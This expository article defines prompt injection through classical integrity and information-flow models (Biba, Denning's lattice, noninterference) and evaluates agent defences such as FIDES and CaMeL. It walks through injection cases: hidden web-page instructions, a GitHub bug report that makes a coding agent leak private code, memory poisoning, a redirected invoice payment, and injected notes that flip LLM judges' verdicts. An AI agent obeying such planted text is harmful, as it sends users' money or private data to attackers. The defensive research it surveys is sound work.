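# Classical integrity models and noninterference as foundations for defining prompt injection

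## What are prompt injection and information flow?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker plants text where the software will read it, and the text changes what the software does. Information flow, an older subject in computer security, concerns which data in a system can affect which other data, and how a designer can restrict that. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, researchers developed several precise models of information flow for shared computers. Since 2025, others have used those models to define prompt injection and to build systems that provably resist it.

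The systems at risk from prompt injection are mostly agents, which use a language model to take actions as well as to answer questions. For example, an agent might send email, edit files or pay bills on someone's behalf.

### The agent loop

The language model inside an agent only turns text into text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, does everything else. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the cycle that the two go through:

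1. The harness builds the context, the single sequence of text that the model reads before it produces its next output. At the start the context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool (a function that reads a mailbox, say, or one that transfers money).
2. The model produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to pass to it.
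3. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs it.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces an answer.

In their notation, a tool is a function $f : D \times str^* \to D \times str$. It takes the current state of the world (mailboxes, bank accounts) and some text arguments, and returns a new state and a text result. The model maps a list of messages and tool descriptions to a tool call or an answer, so its type doesn't include $D$. It can change the world only through calls that the harness runs, and the harness can refuse to run them. A defence can therefore act between steps 2 and 3 without trusting the model.

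The problem starts at step 4. The harness records whether the developer, the user, the model or a tool produced each message, but before each query it joins all the messages into one string. Although markers still separate the messages, the model processes the whole string as one sequence, and text in a tool result can imitate text from the user (Wang, Li and colleagues, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, 2026). Older systems separate data from code more reliably. For example, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes processors that mark a region of memory as writable or executable but never both, so that data from a stranger cannot run as code. Language models have no equivalent protection. Developers train them to ignore instructions in the parts marked as data, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways around this training.

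### Indirect prompt injection

Text is untrusted if someone outside the trusted parties could have chosen its content. Web pages and most emails are untrusted in this sense, even if they are harmless. Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which text that an agent reads as data changes what the agent does, against its user's wishes.

The term "indirect prompt injection" comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023). Until then, people had mostly pictured the attacker as a user typing hostile prompts into a chat window. Greshake and colleagues put the hostile text in material that someone else's assistant would later retrieve. They found, for instance, that hidden instructions on a web page could steer a visitor's Bing chat sidebar. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

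*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) describes a publicly documented attack on coding agents connected to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The attacker wrote a bug report in a public project. When a user asked the agent to deal with the report, text inside it led the agent to fetch information from the user's private projects and publish it in the public one. The agent was acting with the user's permissions, which allowed every step.

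Researchers often measure such attacks with the benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024), which simulates office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. It paired 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) later counted over 900. After each run, deterministic code checks results such as the mailbox or the bank balance to decide whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal came about.

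### Labels and the lattice

Computer security distinguishes confidentiality, which concerns who can learn a piece of data, from integrity, which concerns who can influence it. In the GitHub attack, integrity failed first, when a stranger's text influenced which tools the agent called, and this led to a breach of confidentiality. Prompt injection always involves a failure of integrity, whether or not any data leaks.

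To control either property, a system labels each piece of data to record how far to trust it, who may have influenced it, or who may read it. The standard mathematics comes from Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, which gives every object in a system (a file, a variable, even a user) a label called a security class. Information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second. The relation $A \to B$ means that the policy permits information to flow from class $A$ to class $B$, and the operator $A \oplus B$ gives the label of anything computed from data labelled $A$ and data labelled $B$. The system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation doesn't permit.

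Denning then argues that any consistent policy of this kind, with finitely many labels and none redundant, forms a lattice, which is an ordered set of labels in which any two have a least label above both. A program that copies $a$ into $b$ and then $b$ into $c$ has in effect copied $a$ into $c$, so a policy that permits both steps must also permit $a$ to flow into $c$. The label $A \oplus B$ must lie above both $A$ and $B$, because otherwise an operand could not flow into a result computed from it. It must also be the *least* such label. Suppose the policy lets $a$ and $b$ flow separately into objects labelled $C$. A program can then copy each into its own $C$-labelled variable and multiply the two. The product depends on both $a$ and $b$ and is already labelled $C$, so $A \oplus B$ cannot be higher than $C$. This operation is now usually called the join, written $A \sqcup B$.

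Denning's smallest example has two labels and forbids confidential information from flowing into an unconfidential object. The smallest integrity lattice has the same shape. Costa and colleagues write it as $\mathbf{T} \sqsubseteq \mathbf{U}$, where $\mathbf{T}$ means trusted and $\mathbf{U}$ untrusted. Data may flow from a place labelled trusted to one labelled untrusted, but not the other way. The untrusted label is on top because height in the lattice measures restriction, so data with a higher label may go to fewer places. The join of $\mathbf{T}$ with $\mathbf{T}$ is $\mathbf{T}$, and every other join is $\mathbf{U}$, so a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is.

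In finer lattices, labels identify principals, the people, organisations or programs on whose behalf a system labels data or acts. An integrity label can be the set of principals who may have written the data, with union as the join. If A, B or C could have written one document and B, C or D another, then any of the four could have influenced a text that combines them. For confidentiality, the label is the set of permitted readers, and the join is the intersection.

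Denning also distinguishes explicit flows from implicit ones. Copying $a$ into $b$ is an explicit flow. The statement "if $a = 0$ then $b := 0$" creates an implicit flow, because $a$ determines whether the assignment runs. If $b$ starts at a nonzero value, its final value reveals whether $a$ was zero, even when the assignment doesn't run. Both kinds of flow occur in agents. An email can supply the amount of a payment, which is an explicit flow, and it can also determine whether the agent makes a payment at all, which is an implicit one.

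### Taint and the reference monitor

When untrusted data contributes to a result, the result acquires the untrusted label, or taint. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow taint from variable to variable. Tracking is much cruder with a language model because, although the harness can label each message as it arrives, nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of a context produced which parts of an output. Costa and colleagues therefore have the harness keep one label for the whole context, the join of its messages' labels, and give that label to whatever the model produces.

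This is safe, but labels accumulate until every piece of data has every label and tracking no longer distinguishes anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. In the two-point lattice, reading one email from outside is enough to cause it, because the agent's context is then untrusted for the rest of the session, and so is every tool call that the model proposes.

Labels have no effect until something checks them. The component that does this is a reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) described for the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The monitor stands between programs and the resources they use, and checks each request against a list of what is allowed. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that every request pass through it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson noted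 that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, was too large to meet the last condition, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A second language model monitoring the first would also fail that condition, because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues, it has no formal specification of what it will allow against which it could be verified.

In an agent, the monitor belongs in the harness, where it can check each action the model proposes before it is executed. Costa and colleagues give a rule for consequential actions, meaning tool calls with significant effects, such as making a payment or sending a message. The monitor permits the call only if the label of the call, joined with the labels of all its arguments, is $\mathbf{T}$. This check doesn't depend on whether text looks suspicious, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker. Microsoft's engineering post *Information-flow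 control* describes similar prototypes in GitHub's command-line coding agent and Microsoft's own agent framework. A call that violates the policy is blocked or sent to a human for review.

The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a document about Albert Einstein caused the assistant to store a malicious instruction in its long-term memory, where it influenced later conversations. If the harness labels stored memories as trusted, a stranger's text becomes trusted once it is stored, and the monitor will let it through.

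### Alice's invoice

Suppose Alice tells her assistant to pay the invoice in an email she received. AgentDojo's banking tasks include a similar case, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account.

Alice's request is trusted, so the context starts with the label $\mathbf{T}$. The model proposes to read the email, and the harness reads it and appends the text to the context. Anyone could have sent that email, so its label is $\mathbf{U}$, and the context's label becomes $\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$. The model then proposes a payment of $500 to a supplier's account. The proposal inherits the label $\mathbf{U}$, so the monitor refuses it. The refusal prevents an attacker from misdirecting the payment, but it also leaves Alice's bill unpaid.

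A finer lattice would not solve Alice's problem, because her task requires the email to affect the payment. She left the amount and the payee to the email, so an assistant that paid the same sum to the same account whatever the email contained would be useless to her. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent, meaning that no single sequence of tool calls and final answer is correct for every state the data might be in. Noninterference, the classical condition that changing one set of inputs never changes a given set of outputs, would rule out the task by preventing the email from affecting the payment. It helps somewhat to split the work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but reads only trusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the email but cannot act. The decision to make one payment then comes from Alice alone, but the amount and the account number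 still come from the email.

Researchers can easily miss this problem when testing defences. Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full, and that many defences score well on them by suppressing what the agent reads, which would not work for Alice.

Here are four emails that Alice's assistant might open.

| The email | Does it address an instruction to the payer? | What Alice would want |
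|---|---|---|
| A genuine invoice for $500 | No | Pay the supplier $500 |
| The same invoice, with a line asking the payer to quote reference 1147 | Yes | Pay the supplier $500 and quote the reference |
| A false invoice from an attacker, for work nobody did | No | Pay nothing |
| An invoice with a sentence telling the assistant to pay someone else | Yes | Ignore the sentence |

All four are labeled $\mathbf{U}$, and the monitor blocks the payment in every case. Without a monitor, the agent might make all four payments. Separating instructions from data does not sort the four correctly either, because Alice wants one of the two instructions followed, and the false invoice causes harm without containing an instruction.

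Researchers define prompt injection differently. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines it by an instruction that an attacker wrote and inserted into untrusted content. This definition covers the last email but not the false invoice, which one could fairly call ordinary fraud, since it might fool a human bookkeeper just as well. Chang and colleagues also start from an injected instruction, but insist that nobody can classify it without knowing the user's task. Their example is a document with the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

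They also distinguish attacks that change which actions the agent takes from attacks that change only the arguments of those actions. A second, unrequested payment is an attack of the first kind, and a monitor that knows Alice asked for one payment can catch it. If the sentence in the last email changes only the account number, the agent makes the one payment Alice expected, but to the wrong person. A false invoice that contains no instruction can cause the same transfer.

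The definition above, based on the user's wishes, would count both as attacks. But the harness has only the text and its labels, and Alice states her wishes in one short sentence that leaves the amount and the payee to the email. It is therefore unclear which of the email's influences on the payment are attacks.

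## What does it mean for text to have integrity?

The label $\mathbf{U}$ on Alice's email records only that a stranger could have written it, not whether the invoice is genuine or whether its wording could push the assistant into a bad decision. Computer scientists have used the word "integrity" for all of these concerns, and a defence that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

Provenance is about who could have written or altered a text. Accuracy is about whether the text is true, or at least meets some validity condition, such as an account number having the right number of digits. Invariance is about whether a result stays the same when an attacker changes the input. Provenance and accuracy are properties of the text, but invariance is a property of the system that reads it. The same line at the bottom of an email might cause one assistant to redirect a payment and have no effect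 on another.

Suppose a colleague retypes the supplier's invoice for Alice and enters $5,000 instead of $500. The figure is wrong even though its provenance is good. The supplier's own email gives the correct figure, but it gets the label $\mathbf{U}$ because it comes from an address the harness has never seen. Now suppose Alice can afford only one of two bills this week and asks the assistant to pay the more urgent one. One of the invoices truthfully mentions that the firm has been in business for forty years. This has nothing to do with urgency, but it could still lead the assistant to pay that firm first.

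Provenance is practical to use because a harness can record it without interpreting the text. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes INTACT, a browsing agent that records which party created or modified each element of a web page, shows the model one element at a time, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party. But good provenance doesn't make a text safe to act on. Chang and colleagues give the example of an email that reads "Please get back to me with the IPO details", which could be a colleague's legitimate request or an outsider's injection. The sender's address is usually enough to tell which it is, but not if the attacker works for the company.

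### Five definitions from 1993

The ambiguity is old. Sandhu and Jajodia (1990) noted that database researchers used "integrity" to mean accuracy or validity, whereas security researchers considered accuracy only one part of it. Sandhu (1993), in *On Five Definitions of Data Integrity*, arranged five definitions from the broadest to the most restrictive. Here they are, applied to Alice's accounts:

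| Definition | Data has integrity if | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | It is as good as its users expect | The supplier changes banks, and the account number in Alice's files goes out of date |
| Improper modification | Nobody has changed it improperly | A bookkeeper who may edit the files mistypes an amount |
| Unauthorized modification | Nobody has changed it without permission | An intern who may not edit the files does so |
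| One-way flow | No information has reached it from a less trusted source | Someone copies an account number from a stranger's email into the files |
| No modification | Nothing has changed it, or any change is detectable | A network fault alters a digit in transit and nobody can tell |

The first definition is mostly about accuracy, and it is the only one that data can come to violate even if nobody touches it, for example when the supplier changes banks. The one-way flow definition comes from Biba's model of the 1970s and is about provenance, so copying the account number violates it even if the number is correct. The last definition offers Alice little protection, because a false invoice satisfies it if it arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it.

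Sandhu thought most integrity problems came from well-meaning people doing jobs they had permission to do, and that one-way flow therefore captured "only a very small piece of data integrity". But when a workshop panel discussed the paper, participants objected that there were no widely used measures of data quality, and that without them the first of the broad definitions was "almost vacuous".

### Why noninterference does not ensure accuracy

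Li, Mao and Zdancewic (2003), in *Information Integrity Policies*, sort a textbook's eight meanings of integrity into program correctness, noninterference and data invariants. They explain why noninterference, the condition that untrusted input never changes trusted output, is not enough. Suppose a programmer downloads a function that should add two trusted numbers, $a$ and $b$, but returns $a - a$. The function satisfies noninterference because no untrusted input affects the result, but the result is useless.

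The same fault would do no harm to confidentiality, since scrambling a secret only hides it better. So although the lattices for integrity and confidentiality have the same shape, integrity needs something more: a condition on the content of the data. Li, Mao and Zdancewic write this condition as a computable test $\varphi$, and a program $f$ preserves it if

$$\forall a,\ \varphi(a) \rightarrow \varphi(f(a)).$$

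If nobody has proved that $f$ does this, a wrapper can run $f$, test the result, and substitute a safe value if the test fails. For example, an agent's harness could check that a payment has a positive amount and a well-formed account number. That would catch garbled data, but not a competent attacker's false invoice.

*Unifying Facets of Information Integrity* (Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, 2010) generalises such tests to compare the state before a run with the state after it. Each condition has the form $(e_1, e_2, P)$, where the expression $e_1$ is evaluated before the run, the expression $e_2$ is evaluated after it, and $P$ is a relation that must hold between the two values. For Alice, both expressions could be her bank balance, and $P$ could require that it fall by no more than $500.

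They point out that no condition of this form can express that untrusted input has no influence on trusted output. A $500 payment looks the same whether or not an attacker influenced it. To find out whether an attacker did, we have to ask what the agent would have done with a different email. Confusingly, Birgisson and colleagues use "invariance" for conditions like the one on Alice's balance, which concern accuracy in the sense above. They call independence from untrusted input "information flow".

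Their work also shows how provenance and invariance differ. They describe a monitor that tracks labels while a program runs and checks the before-and-after conditions at the end. It stops a program that copies an untrusted value into a trusted variable and then overwrites that variable with zero. The final value would have been zero whatever the attacker supplied, so the result is invariant, but the monitor blocks the copy because the value came from an untrusted source. Tracking provenance is a safe way to get invariance, but it also rejects some harmless programs.

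### Judgment integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, apply several of these ideas to agents. They argue that an agent should preserve a user's intent when it translates a request into tool calls, just as a compiler should preserve a program's meaning when it translates the program into machine instructions. Untrusted data or untrusted tools can make the agent's translation fail, they argue. Untrusted tools are a danger in systems such as OpenClaw, an agent framework whose users install "skills" written by strangers. They cite an audit of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability.

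They propose four properties that an agent should have:

- **Tool integrity:** every software component does only what its interface and documentation declare. An image-generation skill that also steals the user's login key violates this.
- **Instruction integrity:** every action can be traced to an instruction from an authenticated user. An agent violates this if the user asks for a summary of an email and the agent obeys a line in the email telling it to forward all files. Users can delegate, however: "follow this recipe" authorises the steps in the recipe.
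- **Data-flow integrity:** the arguments of tool calls respect restrictions on where data came from and where it may go. An agent violates this if an injected instruction in a log file leads it to include secret credentials in a report to a teammate.
- **Judgment integrity:** untrusted data does not distort the agent's reasoning. An agent reviewing a paper violates this if it gives a higher score because the paper says that leading experts consider it the best work in the field.

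Tool integrity is a form of program correctness, while instruction and data-flow integrity are mainly about provenance. Judgment integrity is a form of invariance, and Qu and colleagues define it with a formula. Let $q$ be the user's request, $d$ the untrusted data that the agent must read, and $J(q,d)$ the agent's decision, such as a review score. An attacker inserts some content $\delta$ into $d$, giving $d \oplus \delta$. They call the insertion task-irrelevant if a correct reasoner would reach the same "ground-truth answer" with or without it. Judgment integrity requires that, for every task-irrelevant $\delta$,

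$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d).$$

Inserting praise into a paper doesn't change its technical contribution, so it shouldn't change the score. Full noninterference would require the score to stay the same whatever changed in the paper, which would make reviewing pointless. Requiring this only for irrelevant changes lets the data affect the score, as Alice needs.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties are together sufficient because at each step an agent reasons, constructs a tool call or runs one, and at least one of the properties protects each of these operations. They then rate eleven defences, based on how each one works rather than on attacks against it. They find that none fully enforces either tool or judgment integrity. They rate CaMeL, which derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, as fully enforcing instruction and data-flow integrity but not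 enforcing tool or judgment integrity at all. IronClaw, SeClaw and SecureClaw, which protect OpenClaw, partially enforce all four properties, mostly with heuristics that an attacker could get around.

Judgment integrity is the hardest to enforce because the agent has to read the untrusted data to do its job. A harness can prevent untrusted text from choosing a tool, but a model can't review a paper without reading it.

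### What counts as irrelevant?

The formula is too weak in one respect, because an agent that gives every paper the same score satisfies it. Qu and colleagues say that the decision should depend on the task-relevant content, but their formula doesn't require it to depend on anything. A full definition would also require the decision to change when a change in the relevant content alters the right answer. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tests both requirements, using some edits that leave a paper's soundness intact and others that damage it. It finds that automatic reviewers do poorly on the second kind.

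The formula can also conflict with accuracy. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that judge another agent's work and have tools to inspect the results. A separate program could verify the correct verdict on each task. The researchers added a note to each judge's system prompt claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work, and the expert's verdict was always the opposite of the one the judge had reached without the note. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly, then failed the work anyway. An attacker who controlled only the data might have less success, because a note placed partway through the record of the agent's work had roughly half the effect.

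When the judge had been wrong, the expert's verdict was right, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the note corrected 30% of those errors. Brown and colleagues attribute about a third of the corrections to better investigation. The note doesn't change the true answer in either case, so under the formula it is irrelevant and the judge would have to keep its wrong verdicts. An instruction not to defer to earlier reviews had a similar drawback. It cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

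A manipulation attempt can be useful evidence. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a judge using Anthropic's Haiku model was right on 74.6% of items, and on 88.1% after the experimenters added a note addressed to the evaluator. The judge apparently counted the note against the answer that contained it. Alice might reasonably suspect an invoice that contained a message to her software, too.

These experiments had a known right answer, but open-ended judgments may have none, and then it is unclear which insertions are irrelevant. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 papers in both confident and hedged language while preserving their scientific content. As a reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the hedged one in 21.0% of cases, and the reverse in 2.8%. Because a hedge can tell readers how strongly the evidence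 supports a claim, this difference is not clearly a failure of judgment integrity. The hedged versions also scored lower on an automated test of factual consistency with the originals (0.895 against 0.965), so some of the content may have changed with the style. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, accept that clarity and exposition "legitimately matter" in a review.

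Human reviewers can't easily supply the missing standard. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent some papers to two committees, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that 50.6% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This disagreement leaves a tester without a reliable source for the "ground truth" that the formula needs, though a right answer may still exist, since people also disagree about facts. AI reviewers aren't a reliable source either. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), rank correlations between different models' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

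More specific questions may be easier. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that experts assessing individual points from reviews of scientific papers agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a point was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. The comparison is rough because significance had three grades and correctness had only two. One of the two measures that correct for chance agreement does not show this gap.

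Even a clear right answer may depend on facts that the agent doesn't have. Alice should not pay the false invoice, because nobody did the work, but the definition doesn't specify whether the "correct reasoner" knows this. If it does, the invoice is task-irrelevant and paying it violates the formula, even if the assistant can't tell that it is false. If the correct reasoner knows only what is in Alice's request and the email, a convincing false invoice does change the right answer, and the formula allows the payment.

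Qu and colleagues anticipate the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful. They reply that naming the property exposes a gap in existing defences, even if nobody can yet enforce it. That is a good reason to keep the concept, but a test still needs a standard, much as the 1993 panel needed measures of data quality. The user could set that standard. If Alice says to choose between the bills by due date alone, a firm's forty years in business are irrelevant by her rule, and a tester can check whether mentioning them changes the choice.

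### Which meaning does each classical model formalise?

Biba's model formalises provenance by assigning levels of trust and restricting flows from less trusted data to more trusted data. Clark and Wilson's model formalises accuracy by requiring approved programs to preserve validity conditions and by checking the data against the outside world. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference formalises invariance by requiring that no change in the untrusted input, relevant or not, affects trusted output. Myers and Liskov's decentralized labels also formalise provenance, but let each owner of the data state separately who may have written it.

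## How do Biba's rules apply to an agent?

Kenneth Biba set out his integrity policies in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). The US Air Force had commissioned the work for a project to build a secure version of Multics, a multi-user operating system. Military rules already governed who could read classified data, but they did little about sabotage. Biba's example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many programs had a harmless use for it and needed to read it, but hardly anyone should be able to alter it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. No single security level could meet both needs, so Biba added a separate integrity level based on how much damage sabotaging the data could do.

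A hostile program can sabotage a system directly, by overwriting data it should not touch, or indirectly, by planting bad data or code that causes damage when a trusted program uses it. Biba compared direct sabotage to attacking someone with a knife and indirect sabotage to poisoning their food. Indirect prompt injection resembles the poisoning because the attacker never touches Alice's bank account and relies on her assistant to make the payment.

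### The three policies

In Biba's model, subjects act and objects hold information. A running program is a subject, for instance, and a file is an object. Each has an integrity level, $i(s)$ or $i(o)$, and a higher level means more trust. (Costa and colleagues order their labels the other way, with untrusted on top, so they take a join where Biba takes a minimum.)

Under the strict integrity policy, levels never change. A subject $s$ may read an object $o$ only if $i(s) \le i(o)$, and may modify it only if $i(o) \le i(s)$. People usually shorten this to "no read down, no write up". A subject may also invoke another subject only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

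The ban on writing up prevents direct sabotage, and the ban on reading down prevents indirect sabotage. To prove this, Biba considered a chain in which subject $s_1$ reads object $o_1$ and modifies $o_2$, then $s_2$ reads $o_2$ and modifies $o_3$, and so on. At every link,

$$i(o_{k+1}) \le i(s_k) \le i(o_k),$$

so information can never reach an object more trusted than the one it started from. The proof doesn't depend on what any subject does with the information.

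The low-water-mark policy keeps this guarantee without forbidding any reading. A subject may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trusted object it has read. After it reads $o$, its new level is

$$i'(s) = \min(i(s), i(o)),$$

and the ban on writing up then applies at the new level. Biba found that the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior". By reading one file, a program could lose the ability to modify other files it needed, and nothing short of restarting it would restore its level.

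The ring policy keeps levels fixed and bans writing up, but allows all reading. It gives programmers more freedom but prevents only direct sabotage, so each program has to check what it reads. Windows takes a similar approach. Its integrity levels do not stop a program from reading less trusted data, according to Microsoft's *Exploring the Windows Security Survival Guide*. The design relies on programs that handle such data to either run at a lower level or verify it first.

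Biba recommended the strict policy because it offered the strongest practical protection and was simple to understand and verify, but he accepted that some users would find it too cumbersome. The policy denies a subject access to many objects and, as Stony Brook University's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* points out, requires someone to choose each program's level in advance. A text editor at a high level cannot open a downloaded file, while one at a low level cannot save changes to a protected file.

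### How contamination spread in Linux

*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) applied the low-water-mark policy to Linux with two levels. System programs and their settings were high, while most users' files and the network were low. A new process inherited the level of the process that created it. If it then read a low file or received anything from the network, LOMAC demoted it permanently. LOMAC therefore needed no list of dangerous programs, since a program such as a web browser became low as soon as it received outside data. An ordinary user's command shell became low right after login, when it read a settings file from the user's own folder, so every program the user then started was low too.

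LOMAC could not detect whether untrusted data had compromised a program, so it demoted the program either way. Some essential programs could not work under this rule. One of them, pump, set up the computer's network connection by editing protected files on the instructions of a remote server, which is exactly what Fraser wanted LOMAC to prevent. Another copied messages from low-integrity programs into the protected system log. Fraser exempted both from demotion, along with the remote-login program that administrators relied on and a tool for copying downloaded updates into protected folders. An attacker who took over an exempt program while it was running at the high integrity level could damage anything at that level.

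A program that loses its permissions halfway through a job may also fail in ways its programmers never planned for. Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014) call this self-revocation in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*. Their system checks whether opening an untrusted file would lead to self-revocation and, if so, blocks the program from opening it, because programs handle an early failure better than a late one. They also explain that mainstream operating systems had not adopted most advances in information-flow control because strict enforcement can limit what a system can do.

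### Alice's invoice under each policy

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies Biba's rules to agents. A model's integrity level drops when it reads untrusted data, and it is then no longer allowed to authorise consequential actions.

The subject here is best understood as one context rather than the model, because reading an email doesn't alter the model, which can serve a trusted context and an untrusted one at the same time. Within one context, the drop in integrity is permanent. The model rereads the email each time it produces an output, and deleting the email would not help, because the model's later messages may repeat what was in it. Starting a new context is equivalent to restarting Biba's program, provided that nothing from the old context goes into the new one.

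Biba's treatment of code also suits language models. A program gets its instructions by reading the object that contains them, so Biba counted executing code as a kind of reading, under the same rule. Any text a language model reads might work as an instruction, so a rule about reading applies without anyone having to decide which parts of an email are instructions and which are data.

Here is what each policy does when Alice asks her assistant to pay the emailed invoice:

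| Policy | Reading the email | Making the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, context starts trusted | Refused | Impossible, because the model never learns the amount or the account |
| Strict, context starts untrusted | Allowed | Refused |
| Low-water-mark | Allowed, but the context becomes untrusted | Refused |
| Ring | Allowed | Allowed, even if the attacker chose the payee |

The low-water-mark policy also makes the order of tasks matter. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to pay her rent too, and gives the sum and her landlord's account number in her request. If the assistant pays the rent before it opens the email, the payment goes through. If it opens the email first, the monitor refuses the rent payment as well, even though the email has nothing to do with the rent. This is self-revocation again, and a harness can avoid it by giving each task its own context. The rent payment then goes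 through, but the monitor still refuses the invoice payment because it depends on the email.

### Two models at two levels

The split between a privileged and a quarantined model, described earlier, is the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In Biba's terms, the privileged model is a trusted subject and the quarantined model is an untrusted one. The same underlying model can fill both roles, since the roles differ in their contexts and permissions.

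Biba's rule about calls lets the privileged model call the quarantined one, because that call goes down a level. But the reply would have to come back up, either as a call from the quarantined model or as untrusted text for the privileged model to read. The strict policy forbids both, so the two models need something between them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dual LLM pattern solves this with variables. The harness stores untrusted text under a name, and the privileged model can pass that name to a tool or to the quarantined model without seeing the text itself.

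CaMeL, a 2025 system, develops this idea further. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) explains that CaMeL's privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before any untrusted data arrives. For Alice, the program might fetch the supplier's email, have the quarantined model extract the amount and the account number, and make one payment. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against each tool's policy. An email cannot add a second payment, because the program is already written, but it can still supply the account number. The bank tool's policy must therefore specify whether a payment may use an account number from an email.

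CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built the most fully worked-out version of Biba's rules for agents, a planner called FIDES. In the basic agent described earlier, one untrusted email taints every later tool call. FIDES avoids this by comparing the label of each field in a tool result with the label of the context. If showing the field to the model would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Otherwise the model sees the field as usual. For example, a model looking through a mailbox might see when each email arrived but only variable names in place of the text.

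Each tool call then has several labels:

$$f^{\ell}[a_1^{\ell_1}, \ldots, a_n^{\ell_n}].$$

Here $\ell$ is the label of the decision to call tool $f$, and $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n$ are the labels of the tool's arguments. The decision can be trusted even when some arguments are not, so a policy can treat them differently. A policy for sending messages might require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body.

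Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. FIDES reads the emails into one variable, has the quarantined model summarise them into a second, and sends the contents of the second. No untrusted text reaches the planner. An instruction in an email could still make the quarantined model write an empty summary, but it could not change who receives the message or trigger another action.

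Sometimes the planner needs to know what a variable contains to choose its next step. It can open the variable, which permanently taints its context, or ask the quarantined model for a restricted answer such as yes or no, which a policy may allow. FIDES's formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers data that the agent passes along directly but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions.

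With FIDES, the decision to pay Alice's invoice can stay trusted, so the outcome depends on the rule for arguments. If every argument must be trusted, the monitor blocks the payment because the account number came from a stranger. If only the decision must be trusted, the monitor allows the payment whether the invoice is genuine or false.

### What enforcement costs

In 2025 Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an attack whose author knows which tools the agent has. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent, and none succeeded against any agent once they turned policy checks on. With checks on, AgentDojo's own scoring still recorded 3 successes against FIDES and 20 against the basic agent. Costa and colleagues inspected these and rejected them because the monitor had blocked the tool call, the policy allowed the action,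 or the attack had changed only some text. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack got past the policy, though some attackers may still have got something they wanted.

Policy checks made the basic agent much less useful. In banking, it completed 98.8% of tasks without checks but only 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them. Averaged over all four environments, FIDES was 8 percentage points ahead of the basic agent when both had checks, and 16 points ahead with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. But in travel, the basic agent completed 73% of tasks because many tools could run in an untrusted context, while FIDES completed only 41% because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With o1, FIDES reached 68%.

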